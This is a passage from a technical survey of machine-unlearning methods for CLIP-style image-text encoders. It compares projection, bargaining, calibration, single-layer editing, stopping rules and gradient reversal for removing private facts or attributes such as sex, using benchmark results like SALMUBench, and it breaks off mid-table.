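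*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) claims that projection removes the entanglement to first order. This is more careful than *PURGE*, which overstates the protection by calling every projected step "retain-safe". Suppose the retain loss is θ₁ + 5θ₂² and training starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0) as before. The unprojected step raises this loss by η + 20η² and the projected step by 20η². With η = 0.01, projection cuts the increase from 0.012 to 0.002, but with η = 1, it cuts it only from 21 to 20. The convergence theorem for gradient surgery, as restated in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), also requires a limited step size. It further requires two convex losses, and the losses of deep networks are not convex.

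Projecting against features instead of gradients can avoid the limit on step size. *FG-OrIU* (2026) removes from each layer's update ΔW every direction that the features of retained images occupy. If a retained image has features x, then ΔW x = 0, so the layer's output for that image stays the same however large the step.

*Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) projects the forget gradient against three kinds of retained data in turn, but a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose a second retained ability has the gradient (−1, −1). Projecting (0, 2) against it gives (−1, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is −1 again. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* avoids this by first converting the retain gradients into mutually perpendicular directions. In a model with two parameters, protecting two such directions would leave none in which to forget. Real encoders have millions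 of parameters, but each protected direction still leaves fewer directions for forgetting.

In practice, projection may also remove too little of the target attribute. Mandal and Gottwald aimed to reduce the share of generated faces that were male from about 29% to at most 2%. Gradient surgery, a projection method, only reduced it to about 4%, even though it ran for about 20 times as long as their own method.

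### Retain data that miss the ability at risk

No weight or projection can protect an ability that the retain set does not exercise. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* gives an example. To make CLIP forget airplanes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one baseline fine-tuned the image encoder on only the other nine classes. Accuracy on airplanes fell from 81.3% to 0, while accuracy on the nine retained classes rose from 70.4% to 92.6%. But on data outside the retain set, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 0.3% for ImageNet and from 60.9% to 1.1% for a set of food photographs.

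More training on the retain set can make this worse. The same paper's own method also has a stage of training on retained images. After 20 steps of that stage, the model scored 65.6% on the retained classes and 38.1% on ImageNet. After 100 steps, it scored 32.5% and 0.8%.

When the retain data are broad, good average accuracy can hide damage on the examples most similar to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) therefore separates "adjacent" retain data, which resemble the forget set, from "remote" data. On CIFAR-100, its second training stage steadily improved accuracy on the adjacent data while accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero. If the attribute being unlearned is sex, the adjacent abilities would presumably include recognising hairstyles, clothing, expressions and individual people.

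### Bargaining between the gradients

In *MUNBa*, Wu and Harandi measured the forgetting and retaining gradients while making a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn randomly chosen training images. The gradients often conflicted, and one was often so much longer than the other that it almost entirely determined the combined update. Projection removes the conflict but doesn't correct the difference in length.

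Wu and Harandi treat forgetting and preservation as two players who must agree on a direction d. Each player's gain is the dot product of d with its own gradient, and the method chooses the d of limited length that maximises

log(g_r · d) + log(g_f · d)

The logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so this rules out any direction that leaves one player with nothing. Solving the equations gives both gradients the same length before adding them:

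d ∝ g_r/|g_r| + g_f/|g_f|

In the two-parameter example, this gives λ = 1/√5, or about 0.45. The retain loss falls by 0.55η and the forget loss by 1.24η, so the two improve equally relative to the lengths of their gradients. A direction that lowers both losses exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The guarantee again applies only to small steps. Equal lengths are not always desirable, because before the model has been damaged, the retain gradient may be mostly noise, and the rule scales it up to match the forget gradient.

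One of the tests removed a breed from CLIP's knowledge of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy on removed breed | Accuracy on pets test set | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 52.2 | 79.1 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the other breeds | 2.5 | 91.1 | 56.1 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 12.8 | 79.4 | 59.8 |
| *MUNBa* | 2.5 | 95.0 | 59.4 |

Fine-tuning on the other breeds, with no forget loss, removed the unwanted breed as thoroughly as bargaining did. Training a model to predict 36 names is apparently enough to make it stop predicting the 37th. Bargaining did better in the last column, where it lost 0.7 points and fine-tuning lost 4.0. When three breeds had to be removed, the model trained with bargaining still recognised them 32.5% of the time. Wu and Harandi also removed people from a face-identity classifier. Its accuracy on those people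 fell to zero, and its test accuracy (87.2%) was about the same as a retrained model's (87.0%).

### Separate terms for separate pairs

Other methods change the losses themselves. Full sign reversal both pushes matching pairs apart and pulls mismatched pairs together, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Calibration*, give these two effects separate terms. Their forget loss is

β E[s(matching)] − α E[s(mismatched)] + γ E[log E exp(s)]

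where s is the scaled similarity and E an average. The β term pushes each forget image away from its own caption. The γ term is the half of the contrastive loss that keeps an image away from other texts, and it has its normal sign, because reversing it would harm general performance. The α term pulls together mismatched pairs within the forget set. The whole forget loss has a weight equal to the size of the forget set divided by that of the retain set.

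The α term is partly meant to make unlearning visible. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs can compare embeddings before and after, but may see very little change. Wang and colleagues retrained an image encoder without 4,500 of its training images and measured the similarity between its embeddings of two altered versions of the same image. For the deleted images, this similarity fell by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.081, so someone with only a few photographs could easily see no drop. The α term changes the similarities between different images in a way the owner can see. This is evidence that the company altered the model, but not that the information is gone.

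In the CLIP experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a random 10% of the image-text pairs in MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 captioned photographs. The table gives average similarities multiplied by 100.

| | Pairs to forget | Retained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 49.8 | 62.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained pairs | 54.8 | 58.7 |
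| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 49.2 | 58.6 |
| Alignment Calibration | 51.2 | 60.8 |

Gradient ascent alone had almost no effect, which is consistent with its small initial gradients on well-matched pairs, though a larger step size might have changed that. Adding a retain loss brought the forget pairs closest to the retrained model but lowered the similarity of the retained pairs by 3.5 points. Fine-tuning without any forget loss lowered it by almost as much, so the extra training probably caused most of the drop. Alignment Calibration was the best compromise. However, the forget set was random, so the experiment did not remove any concept, and a model retrained on the other 90% would still recognize dogs, for example.

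In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) used the method to remove the concept of dogs. They compared CLIP with MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space that expands exponentially away from its centre. For MERU, they replaced cosine similarity with negative hyperbolic distance and added terms that disturb the hierarchy of concepts and keep the unwanted pairs near the centre.

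After unlearning, accuracy on dogs in CIFAR-10 fell from 66.4% to 21.2% in CLIP and from 94.6% to 0 in MERU. MERU also lost accuracy on retained classes in the pets dataset, falling from 72.0% to 66.3%, while CLIP's accuracy there hardly changed. On STL-10, another set of everyday objects, the same unlearned CLIP still recognised 83.1% of dogs and MERU 38.0%, so successful removal on one dataset may not hold on another. These figures come from a single training run per setting.

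Pujol Vidal and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions before and after unlearning. In both models, the images still formed separate clusters by class. In MERU, the images also moved much farther from the centre, while the dog texts stayed near it and shifted towards the cat texts. Two-dimensional plots can mislead, but we would expect the image clusters to remain if the method broke the link to the word "dog" and left the visual information in place.

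### Staying close to the original model

*CLIPErase* adds a third term to the joint objective:

L = L_retain + 3 L_forget + 3 L_consistency

L_forget is the average similarity of the unwanted pairs. The consistency term compares the embeddings of retained images and texts with those from the original model. It turns each embedding into a probability distribution and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the two models' distributions.

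Adding the terms one by one on CIFAR-100 gave these accuracies:

| Terms in use | Unwanted class, % | Other classes, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| Forgetting | 18.6 | 64.1 |
| Forgetting and retention | 9.4 | 73.1 |
| All three | 0 | 90.8 |

The last figure is puzzling because a penalty for departing from the original model should keep accuracy near 73%, not raise it by 18 points. Training on CIFAR-100 images may have caused the increase. If so, the test measures how well the model adapted to that dataset as well as how well it kept its old abilities.

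The extra machinery also brought little over sign reversal with a retain loss, which scored 0% and 90.0% in the main CIFAR-100 comparison, against 0% and 91.0% for *CLIPErase*. On Flickr30K, whose photographs have full-sentence captions, the original model ranked the right image first for 22.8% of retained captions. *CLIPErase* managed 17.7% and the simpler method 16.3%, but the simpler method forgot slightly more. (Selvas-Sala and colleagues compared *CLIPErase* with plain sign reversal independently, as the next section describes.)

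### Changing fewer parameters

A model can also keep its abilities if most of its parameters stay as they were. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, or SLUG, changes one layer, once. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of both losses on the original model. The retain loss is contrastive. The forget loss is based on cosine similarity, because the contrastive loss proved ineffective for forgetting.
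2. For each layer, divide the length of the forget gradient by the length of the layer's parameters, which measures the layer's importance for forgetting. Also compute the cosine between the two gradients.
3. Keep the layers for which no other layer is better on both counts, that is, more important and closer to a right angle between the gradients.
4. Move a chosen layer along its forget gradient, and find the step size by repeatedly halving the search range while checking accuracy on a small validation set.

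The CLIP experiments removed celebrities, using 1,000 to 6,000 image-text pairs for each person and about 7,900 retained images.

| | Accuracy on removed person, % | Accuracy on CelebA identities, % | Accuracy on ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 24.9 | 35.9 |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
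| SLUG | 0 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

With the lower learning rate, gradient ascent appears harmless on ImageNet but still lowers the score on celebrities by 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 for SLUG. SLUG's step size was tuned on a sample of the test data, so part of the difference may come from stopping at the right moment.

The choice of layer mattered. ImageNet accuracy was 21.0% when the layer was chosen by importance alone and 31.1% when it was chosen by gradient angle alone, slightly worse than the 33.4% for a random layer. Updating every layer with the same one-step procedure gave 59.7%, so preserving ImageNet accuracy did not require confining the change to one layer. The gain from using a single layer was again in celebrity accuracy, which was 58.3%, against 53.7% when every layer was updated.

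The paper acknowledges that attackers might recover what SLUG removes. In a later test by other researchers, SLUG also failed at retention. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied SLUG to a model that answers questions about images and tested it on sketches, which were absent from the unlearning data. SLUG scored 99.5 out of 100 for forgetting and 18.5 for retention. *RAZOR* (2026) builds on SLUG's set-up but chooses layers by a different rule. It also targets identities, objects and styles.

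*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups* chooses several layers and then repairs the damage. It is for developers who want to forget one subgroup, such as marmosets, and keep similar ones, such as other monkeys, without access to CLIP's training data. The method has three stages:

- Forgetting. For each layer of the image encoder, compute how sensitive the similarities are to its parameters on the forget set, relative to the retain set. Then lower the similarity of the unwanted pairs by training small added matrices in the layers with the highest ratios.
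- Reminding. Fine-tune on retained images, after altering them slightly so that their statistics inside the network match those of CLIP's original training data.
- Restoring. Average the parameters with those of the original model, choosing the proportions by accuracy on a small calibration set.

Accuracy on marmosets fell from 51.0% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 50.2% on the other monkeys and from 59.8% to 54.5% on ImageNet. Gradient ascent alone left accuracy at 0.9% on the other monkeys and 32.2% on ImageNet.

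Most of the protection seems to come from averaging the unlearned model with the original, which trades forgetting for retention much as λ does. In the airplane experiment with a larger encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 1.0% at the settings closest to the unlearned model. The chosen setting raised it to 41.2%, with 8.8% accuracy on airplanes. A setting still closer to the original raised it to 60.5%, but the model then recognised 68.8% of airplanes, almost as many as before unlearning. These results imply that the averaging coefficient is the original model's share, although the paper's formula assigns it to the unlearned model.

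### An attribute that every face has

These experiments on CLIP removed random pairs, animals, objects, celebrities and drawing styles rather than sex, age or race. Each removed target is absent from most images, so the obvious retain set is everything else. There is no such retain set for sex. For example, *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* sorts all 19,962 faces in CelebA's test set into four groups by age and sex, which leaves no faces without these attributes.

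Several of the safeguards therefore help preserve the attribute that unlearning is meant to remove. Feature projection like that in *FG-OrIU* keeps a layer's response to retained images exactly the same, so if those images include men and women, it also keeps the difference between the layer's responses to them. A consistency term computed on faces penalises any change to embeddings that encode sex, and averaging with the original model restores some of that encoding. Leaving faces out of the retain set would avoid these problems, but then nothing would protect the encoder's other abilities with faces.

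Alignment Calibration has the same trouble as sign reversal when captions are identical. If every caption reads "a photo of a woman", its α and β terms oppose each other.

The attribute may also be hard to locate. Sourget and colleagues plotted chest X-ray embeddings along their directions of greatest variation and saw no clear pattern by sensitive attribute, although simple classifiers could recover the attributes from the same embeddings. A method that edits one layer must find a layer where forgetting does little harm to other abilities. One such method found a suitable layer for individual celebrities, but that is weak evidence that one exists for an attribute every person has.

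A retain set for unlearning sex would have to be defined by the abilities to keep instead of by images. A photograph of a woman on a horse could be in the forget set with the caption "a woman" and in the retain set with "a person riding a horse". The second caption trains the encoder to keep recognizing the horse without rewarding it for matching the word "woman". Retain captions can still reward some information about sex, for example if they mention a beard or a dress. For the Dunedin X-rays, the equivalent retain loss would cover only the pneumothorax diagnosis and let the rest of the embedding change.

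## How far to push, and what happens beyond that point

A retain loss or a projection limits the damage from each unlearning step, but neither determines how many steps to take. For CLIP, the best evidence on when to stop comes from SALMUBench, the benchmark of faces and private facts, because its clean model provides an approximate target for unlearning.

### A benchmark with a known answer

Selvas-Sala and colleagues began with 1,000 computer-generated faces and made about 100 pictures of each, varying the camera angle, setting and expression. After discarding flawed pictures, they kept the 774 people who still had at least 50. They gave each person an invented name, city, phone number, email address, bank account number, job and blood type. Every picture has a caption stating one of these facts. A language model reworded the captions, so an unlearning method has to break the link between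 face and fact rather than target one stock phrase.

The two CLIP models started from the same random seed and trained for 32 passes over their data, one with the roughly 60,000 private pairs and one without them.

An unlearning method receives 30,468 of the private pairs as its forget set. Two other groups of private pairs stay hidden from it:

- all the pairs for about 190 people who do not appear in the forget set;
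- half of the facts about another 387 people, whose remaining facts are in the forget set.

Suppose the forget set contains a woman's phone number but not her occupation. If the model can no longer correctly output her occupation or a stranger's phone number after unlearning, the method has erased too much.

### Twenty passes of sign reversal

Selvas-Sala and colleagues ran sign reversal for up to 20 passes, each with as many examples as the forget set. The first three results columns are average cosine similarities. The retrieval score is again the average reciprocal rank of the correct caption, so a perfect score is 1.

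| Passes | Forget pairs | People never targeted | Faces with ordinary captions | Retrieval score | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.314 | 0.306 | 0.179 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.009 | 63.0 |
| 10 | −0.206 | −0.201 | 0.078 | 0.007 | 61.9 |
| 15 | −0.450 | −0.449 | −0.049 | 0.006 | 60.4 |
| 20 | −0.646 | −0.649 | −0.162 | 0.006 | 58.7 |
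| Clean model | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 63.3 |

If similarity fell steadily between the first and fifth passes, it reached the clean model's level during the fourth. The loss function does not change at that level, and training continued past it. An average similarity of −0.646 corresponds to an angle of about 130° between a face and its caption, up from 71° at the start.

Average similarity for people not targeted for unlearning fell with the forget set's and stayed within 0.01 of it at every checkpoint. The same was true of the hidden facts about partly targeted people, for which average similarity ended at −0.638. As the earlier analysis implies, the contrastive loss does nothing to prevent such a general fall.

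Sign reversal also pushed similarity too low before the model had finished forgetting. After five passes, the model's average similarity was already 0.087 below the clean model's, but its retrieval score was still 0.009 and it picked the right name for a face 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.001 and 1.1% for the clean model. Lowering every similarity by the same amount leaves the ranking of the captions unchanged, so a model can have a very low average and still rank the private fact too high. The next 15 passes reduced the retrieval score by only 0.003, while average similarity fell by another 0.70.

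### Why an ordinary test misses the damage

A typical evaluation measures forgetting on the forget set and general ability on a retain set or a standard benchmark. By that standard, the model looks good after ten passes. Its retrieval score has fallen by 97%, and it has lost 1.9 points on ImageNet.

ImageNet accuracy depends only on which class name is closest to the image. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", and training subtracts 0.4 from both. The model still classifies the photograph correctly, but a program that accepts any pair above 0.2 as a match would now reject the right caption. ImageNet's images also mainly show objects and animals, which have little in common with portraits and phone numbers.

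An evaluation that treats lower as better cannot detect the problem on the forget set, because −0.646 looks like an improvement on 0.142. Detecting it requires examples that resemble the forget set but are not in it. Gradient ascent on real celebrities caused similar hidden damage, and *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* concludes that repeated gradient ascent needs early stopping.

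### How other methods fail

Selvas-Sala and colleagues tested eight other methods, including the direct minimisation of similarity discussed earlier. "Shuffled captions" swaps the captions of the forget images and then trains on them normally, while "generic captions" replaces the private captions with harmless descriptions. DELETE, originally designed for image classifiers, lowers the similarity of forget pairs while holding other pairs at their original values. VLUnlearn moves the images and texts of forget pairs apart, with separate terms to preserve other knowledge. The table below gives results after five passes, including results for *CLIPErase*, whose three-part loss the previous section described.

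| Method | Forget pairs | People never targeted | Retrieval score | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 63.0 |
| Direct minimisation | −0.429 | −0.420 | 0.001 | 61.5 |
| Shuffled captions | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.004 | 54.8 |
| Generic captions | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.055 | 62.9 |
| *CLIPErase* | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 63.4 |
| DELETE | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 63.2 |
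| VLUnlearn | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.001 | 63.8 |

Selvas-Sala and colleagues distinguish three types of failure. Shuffled captions and direct minimisation are "catastrophically damaging" because they remove the targeted information but also damage the model's general ability. Generic captions are "ineffective" because they leave too many private facts retrievable. Sign reversal, DELETE and *CLIPErase* show "over-generalized forgetting", meaning that they preserve most general ability but also weaken untargeted associations.

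Selvas-Sala and colleagues link over-generalisation to pushing the similarity of the forget pairs below the clean model's 0.142, but the problem appears wider in their own results. With every method, including VLUnlearn, people who were never targeted ended up at almost the same similarity as the forget set, so none of the methods was selective by this measure. However, the measure is an average, so it does not show whether the model could still pick out a hidden person's own caption from the rest.

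*CLIPErase* and DELETE have one clear advantage over sign reversal because they settle. After 20 passes, the average similarity of their forget pairs was 0.019 and 0.012, while sign reversal had reached −0.646. The benchmark's versions of both methods use squared-error losses on the similarities, and the results suggest that the target for forget pairs was zero. If so, both methods settle at the wrong value. Replacing zero with 0.142 would be easy to try.

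The comparison between methods is not entirely fair, because their learning rates differ. The rate for shuffled captions was about 17 times that for sign reversal, which may account for some of the damage to ImageNet accuracy. Selvas-Sala and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate for two of the methods, keeping the budget at five passes. Generic captions never reached the clean model's retrieval score at any rate, and higher rates reduced ImageNet accuracy. Sign reversal could reach that score, but only by pushing similarity far below the clean model's level, and ImageNet accuracy eventually collapsed. Those two failures seem to come from the objectives themselves, but the study did not run this test on the other methods.

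Surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated pairs for the equivalent of one pass, with no forget data, reduced the retrieval score from 0.236 to 0.004 and slightly raised ImageNet accuracy. That run also used the higher learning rate and made eight times as many updates per pass as sign reversal. Even so, the private facts were evidently easy to remove. An encoder's knowledge of sex would probably be much harder to remove this way, because huge numbers of ordinary captions reinforce it.

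### Unlearning what was never learned

Selvas-Sala and colleagues also applied four methods to the clean model, which had no private facts to forget. A safe method would have left the model almost unchanged. Generic captions came close, raising the average similarity of the forget pairs from 0.142 to 0.147 and lowering ImageNet performance by 0.7 points. Shuffled captions raised the similarity to 0.185 and lowered ImageNet performance by 2.7 points.

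Sign reversal lowered the similarity to −0.114 in five passes, and direct minimisation to −0.371. The drop under sign reversal was 0.256, almost the same as the 0.267 drop in the model that had memorised the facts, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%, so it again did not reveal a problem.

### A stopping rule

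A raw similarity means little without something to compare it with. *Captured by Captions* (2025) defines CLIP's memorisation of an image-text pair as the pair's alignment score in the trained model minus its score in a model trained without that pair. Applying the same subtraction to average cosine similarity gives

m(θ) = s(θ) − s_ref

where s(θ) is the average over the forget set and s_ref is the reference model's average. On SALMUBench, m starts at 0.180. Unlearning should bring it to zero, but sign reversal took it to −0.087 after five passes and −0.788 after 20.

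The reference level for similarity or skill is usually above zero. The clean model matches faces to private captions slightly better than chance, probably because the invented names suit the apparent sex and ethnicity of the faces. It named people correctly 1.1% of the time, while guessing among the roughly 580 names would give about 0.2%. *CLIPErase* and DELETE both scored 0.0%, so they removed some ordinary inference along with the private facts. In finance, *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) retrained a forecasting model without any data from 2020. The retrained model scored 0.51 for predictive skill on that year, against 0.55 for the original. Pushing the original towards random predictions would have taken it further from the retrained model.

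Overshooting can also harm privacy. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) note that unusually poor performance on an example can reveal that someone asked for its deletion. For privacy, they therefore want the error on the forget set to match that of a model retrained without that set. For removing bias, they want the error as high as possible. That makes sense when the forget set's labels are wrong and the model should never repeat them, but not for an attribute with two values, because maximum error then only means that the model has swapped the labels.

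A practical rule for sign reversal would be:

1. Before unlearning, set s_ref and decide how far the similarity of held-out associations may fall.
2. Save checkpoints often and measure both the forget set and the held-out associations at each one.
3. Stop when the forget average reaches s_ref, or earlier if the held-out associations fall too far.

Checking often means checking several times per pass. A pass on SALMUBench has 119 updates and lowered similarity by about 0.065 at this stage, so checking every ten updates would locate the crossing to within about 0.005. None of the published checkpoints is close to the crossing.

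In this experiment, the held-out stopping condition would have ended the run well before the forget set reached 0.142, because the held-out and forget-set averages fell together. Stopping at 0.142 instead would have prevented the worst distortion, but the average for people who were never targeted would have dropped to about the same level. If the held-out associations fall as fast as the forget set, better timing cannot make the method selective, and the developer needs a different loss or different data.

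### Estimating the reference level

Training a second CLIP model just to find s_ref would defeat the purpose of unlearning. For SALMUBench, training took about 65 hours on 128 high-end processors.

A public model can sometimes stand in for the clean model. Selvas-Sala and colleagues measured the similarity of their private pairs in an independent CLIP model of the same design, trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. The average was 0.149, only 0.007 above the clean model's. But the facts in those pairs were invented, so no outside model could have learned them. With a real person, a public model may well have trained on the same web pages, which would make its similarity too high a target. Models can also differ in their general level of similarity, so it would be wise to check first that the two agree on ordinary captions.

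The alternative is to measure the original model on examples it has never seen. Kurmanji and colleagues do something close to this in a procedure they call rewinding. They save a checkpoint after every pass and run unlearning to the end. Then they measure the final model's error on a validation set with the same distribution as the forget set, and go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) calls this stopping decision an important contribution of their method, because a very large error on the forget set is not always ideal.

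Rewinding assumes that unlearning leaves the model's results on the validation examples roughly unchanged, but sign reversal would change them. Even in the clean model, which had never seen the private pairs, their similarity fell by 0.256 in five passes. A reference measured at the end of a long run would therefore be too low, and the rule would choose a checkpoint that had already overshot. With sign reversal, the reference should be measured before unlearning starts.

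For SALMUBench, that would mean inventing new people and facts in the same style and measuring the similarity between their portraits and captions in the original model. The new faces and names would need the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the forget set, since some names suit some faces better than others. The estimate could still be too high if training on 60,000 private captions had taught the model to match portraits with captions of that kind in general.

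Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, builds such a measurement into the training loss for language models. The target is a range of losses, estimated in advance from matched texts that the model never trained on. If ℓ is the loss on a forget example and [a, b] is the target range, the objective for that example is

h(a − ℓ) + γ h(ℓ − b)

where h is a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones, and γ sets the strength of the upper limit. Below the range this acts like gradient ascent. Inside it the push fades, and above it the direction reverses.

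In a test on news articles, 12.5% of the examples were inside the range after 40 steps, 57.5% were below it and 30% were above it. When Yao left out the upper limit, 47% were above the range. The average can therefore be close to the reference even when many examples have gone too far and many others not far enough. A fixed number of steps proved unreliable, as 50 steps left 93% of examples short of the target with one random seed. Yao also warns that a large calibration set still gives the wrong target if it does not match the forget set.

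Targets may need to differ between groups as well. In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers with forget sets dominated by a few classes, and found that the unlearned model differed most from a retrained model on the rarest classes. Their method compares the model's confidence on each forget example with its confidence on unseen examples of the same class, and adjusts the strength of unlearning accordingly.

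Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the underlying difficulty the "missing targets" problem. Each example has its own correct loss, nobody knows what it is, and different examples reach theirs at different times. No single stopping time suits all of them. Their solution is to predict what a retrained model would output for each example x:

h(x) = f(x) − Σ_{i in forget set} β_i(x)

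Here, f(x) is the original model's output, and β_i(x) estimates how much training example i contributed to it. They then fine-tune the model to match h(x) on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Because the loss is smallest at the target, extra training does little harm. When they used a retrained model's actual outputs as targets, examples generally stayed unlearned as training continued, and fine-tuning needed less than 5% of the compute for full retraining.

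Estimating β takes the most compute. In the main version, Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 small image classifiers on random subsets of the data. Training that many CLIP models of SALMUBench's size isn't feasible. An approximation that needs less compute also worked, though less well, and it is unclear whether it would be accurate enough for a large image-text encoder.

### From private facts to sex or age

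SALMUBench measures whether a face still matches a text. All its scores, including "visual identity integrity" (the average similarity between faces and ordinary captions), use both the image and text encoders, so none shows what a probe could recover from the image embedding alone.

The benchmark also has no relearning test, which Selvas-Sala and colleagues list as future work. Reaching the reference level does not show how quickly a model would relearn what was removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models trained to reproduce a reference model's outputs almost perfectly still relearned the unwanted material significantly faster than the reference model did.

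Unlearning a person's attributes can also leave a model able to identify that person from other clues. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that accept images, using 60 fictitious people. In one small model, gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced correct answers about the forgotten people's attributes from 98.6% to 44.8%. The model still identified them from other clues 55.5% of the time, down from 68.2%.

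If the stopping rule were applied to sex, the reference would be a model trained on hundreds of millions of captions with no names, pronouns or other words that reveal sex. Even that model would probably separate many women from men by hair, clothing and facial features. A developer who only wants to undo what the captions taught could accept that degree of separation, but one who wants the attribute gone could not. The same conflict appears in SALMUBench, which treats its clean model's ability to match names to the right sort of face as something to keep.

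For an attribute with two values, it is more useful to monitor each image's similarity to "a photo of a woman" minus its similarity to "a photo of a man", averaged separately for women and men. Training should stop when the two averages are equal, before their order reverses. A general fall in similarity cancels out of this measure, so the developer would have to check for it separately, using held-out captions about the same people's age, clothing and activities.

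## Reversing the gradient of an attribute classifier

A reversed alignment loss needs a stopping rule because it keeps pushing images of women away from the text "a woman" after they stop matching it. An older method replaces the text with a classifier. The classifier learns to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the encoder trains to increase the classifier's loss. If the encoder swaps the embeddings of women and men, the classifier learns the new arrangement and the swap no longer raises its loss.

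### The gradient reversal layer

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, developed the method for a different problem. They had labels for one kind of image, such as computer-generated house numbers, but not for another, such as photographs of real house numbers. If the two kinds had indistinguishable embeddings, a task classifier trained on the first should also work on the second.

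Their network has an encoder with parameters θ_f, a task classifier with parameters θ_y, and a second classifier, with parameters θ_d, that predicts which kind of image the embedding came from. To remove a protected attribute, one trains the second classifier to predict sex or race instead. The objective is

E = L_task(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_attr(θ_f, θ_d)

The encoder and the task classifier minimise E. The attribute classifier maximises it, which means minimising L_attr because of the minus sign. With step size μ, the updates are

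θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_attr/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_attr/∂θ_d

Only the encoder's update contains a reversed gradient. To implement this in standard training software, Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attribute classifier. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so ordinary training on L_task + L_attr performs all three updates. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses a layer that multiplies by −1 and puts λ on the loss. A small λ then also weakens the attribute classifier's own gradient, unless the programmer corrects for it.

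At the start of training, the attribute classifier knows nothing and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually. If p is the fraction of training completed,

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

The schedule, which was not tuned, rises from 0 at the start to 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point.

On handwritten digits blended with colour photographs, the method raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5% without using any labels from that set. Training with those labels gave 98.9%. Ganin and Lempitsky observed that adaptation worked better when the second classifier's error was high, and they suggested using that error to choose settings. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, applied the layer to protected attributes such as age and gender.

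In CLIP, the alignment loss can serve as L_task. It keeps its normal sign, so the model still learns to match images with captions, and only the attribute classifier's gradient is reversed.

### Why a swap does not last

Suppose that an embedding is a single number, a for every woman and −a for every man, and that the attribute classifier gives an embedding x the probability σ(wx) of being a woman's. At first a and w are both positive, so the classifier is right. The reversed gradient lowers a at the rate

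λ w σ(−wa)

This rate is still positive when a reaches zero, so the groups swap sides. If w were fixed, they would keep moving apart, just as they do with a fixed text. But training the classifier changes w at the rate a σ(−wa), which is negative when a is negative. Eventually w also becomes negative, and the reversed gradient starts pushing the women back.

Removal corresponds to a = 0 and w = 0, but training may never settle there. Close to that point, a changes at a rate of about −λw/2 and w at about a/2, so the pair circles it. With λ = 1 and simultaneous steps of size μ, each step increases the distance from the point by a factor of √(1 + μ²/4). In real networks, other influences such as the task loss may damp or worsen the cycle. Still, this behavior may explain why *BLIND* (2022), a study of bias removal in language models, found this kind of training "highly unstable and impractical".

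### Aiming for an uninformative prediction

The reversed loss is largest when the attribute classifier is confidently wrong. A confusion loss instead aims for equal probabilities. If p_k is the classifier's probability for group k out of N, the loss for one example is

L_conf = −(1/N) Σ_k log p_k

It is smallest when every p_k is 1/N. The true group does not appear in the formula, so a wrong answer earns nothing.

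The table compares the forces on the women's position in the example above, with w = 10 and λ = 1. Positive numbers push a down. The middle column shows a variant from Ganin and Lempitsky's appendix, in which the encoder trains with the normal sign on swapped labels.

| Women's position a | Reversed loss | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
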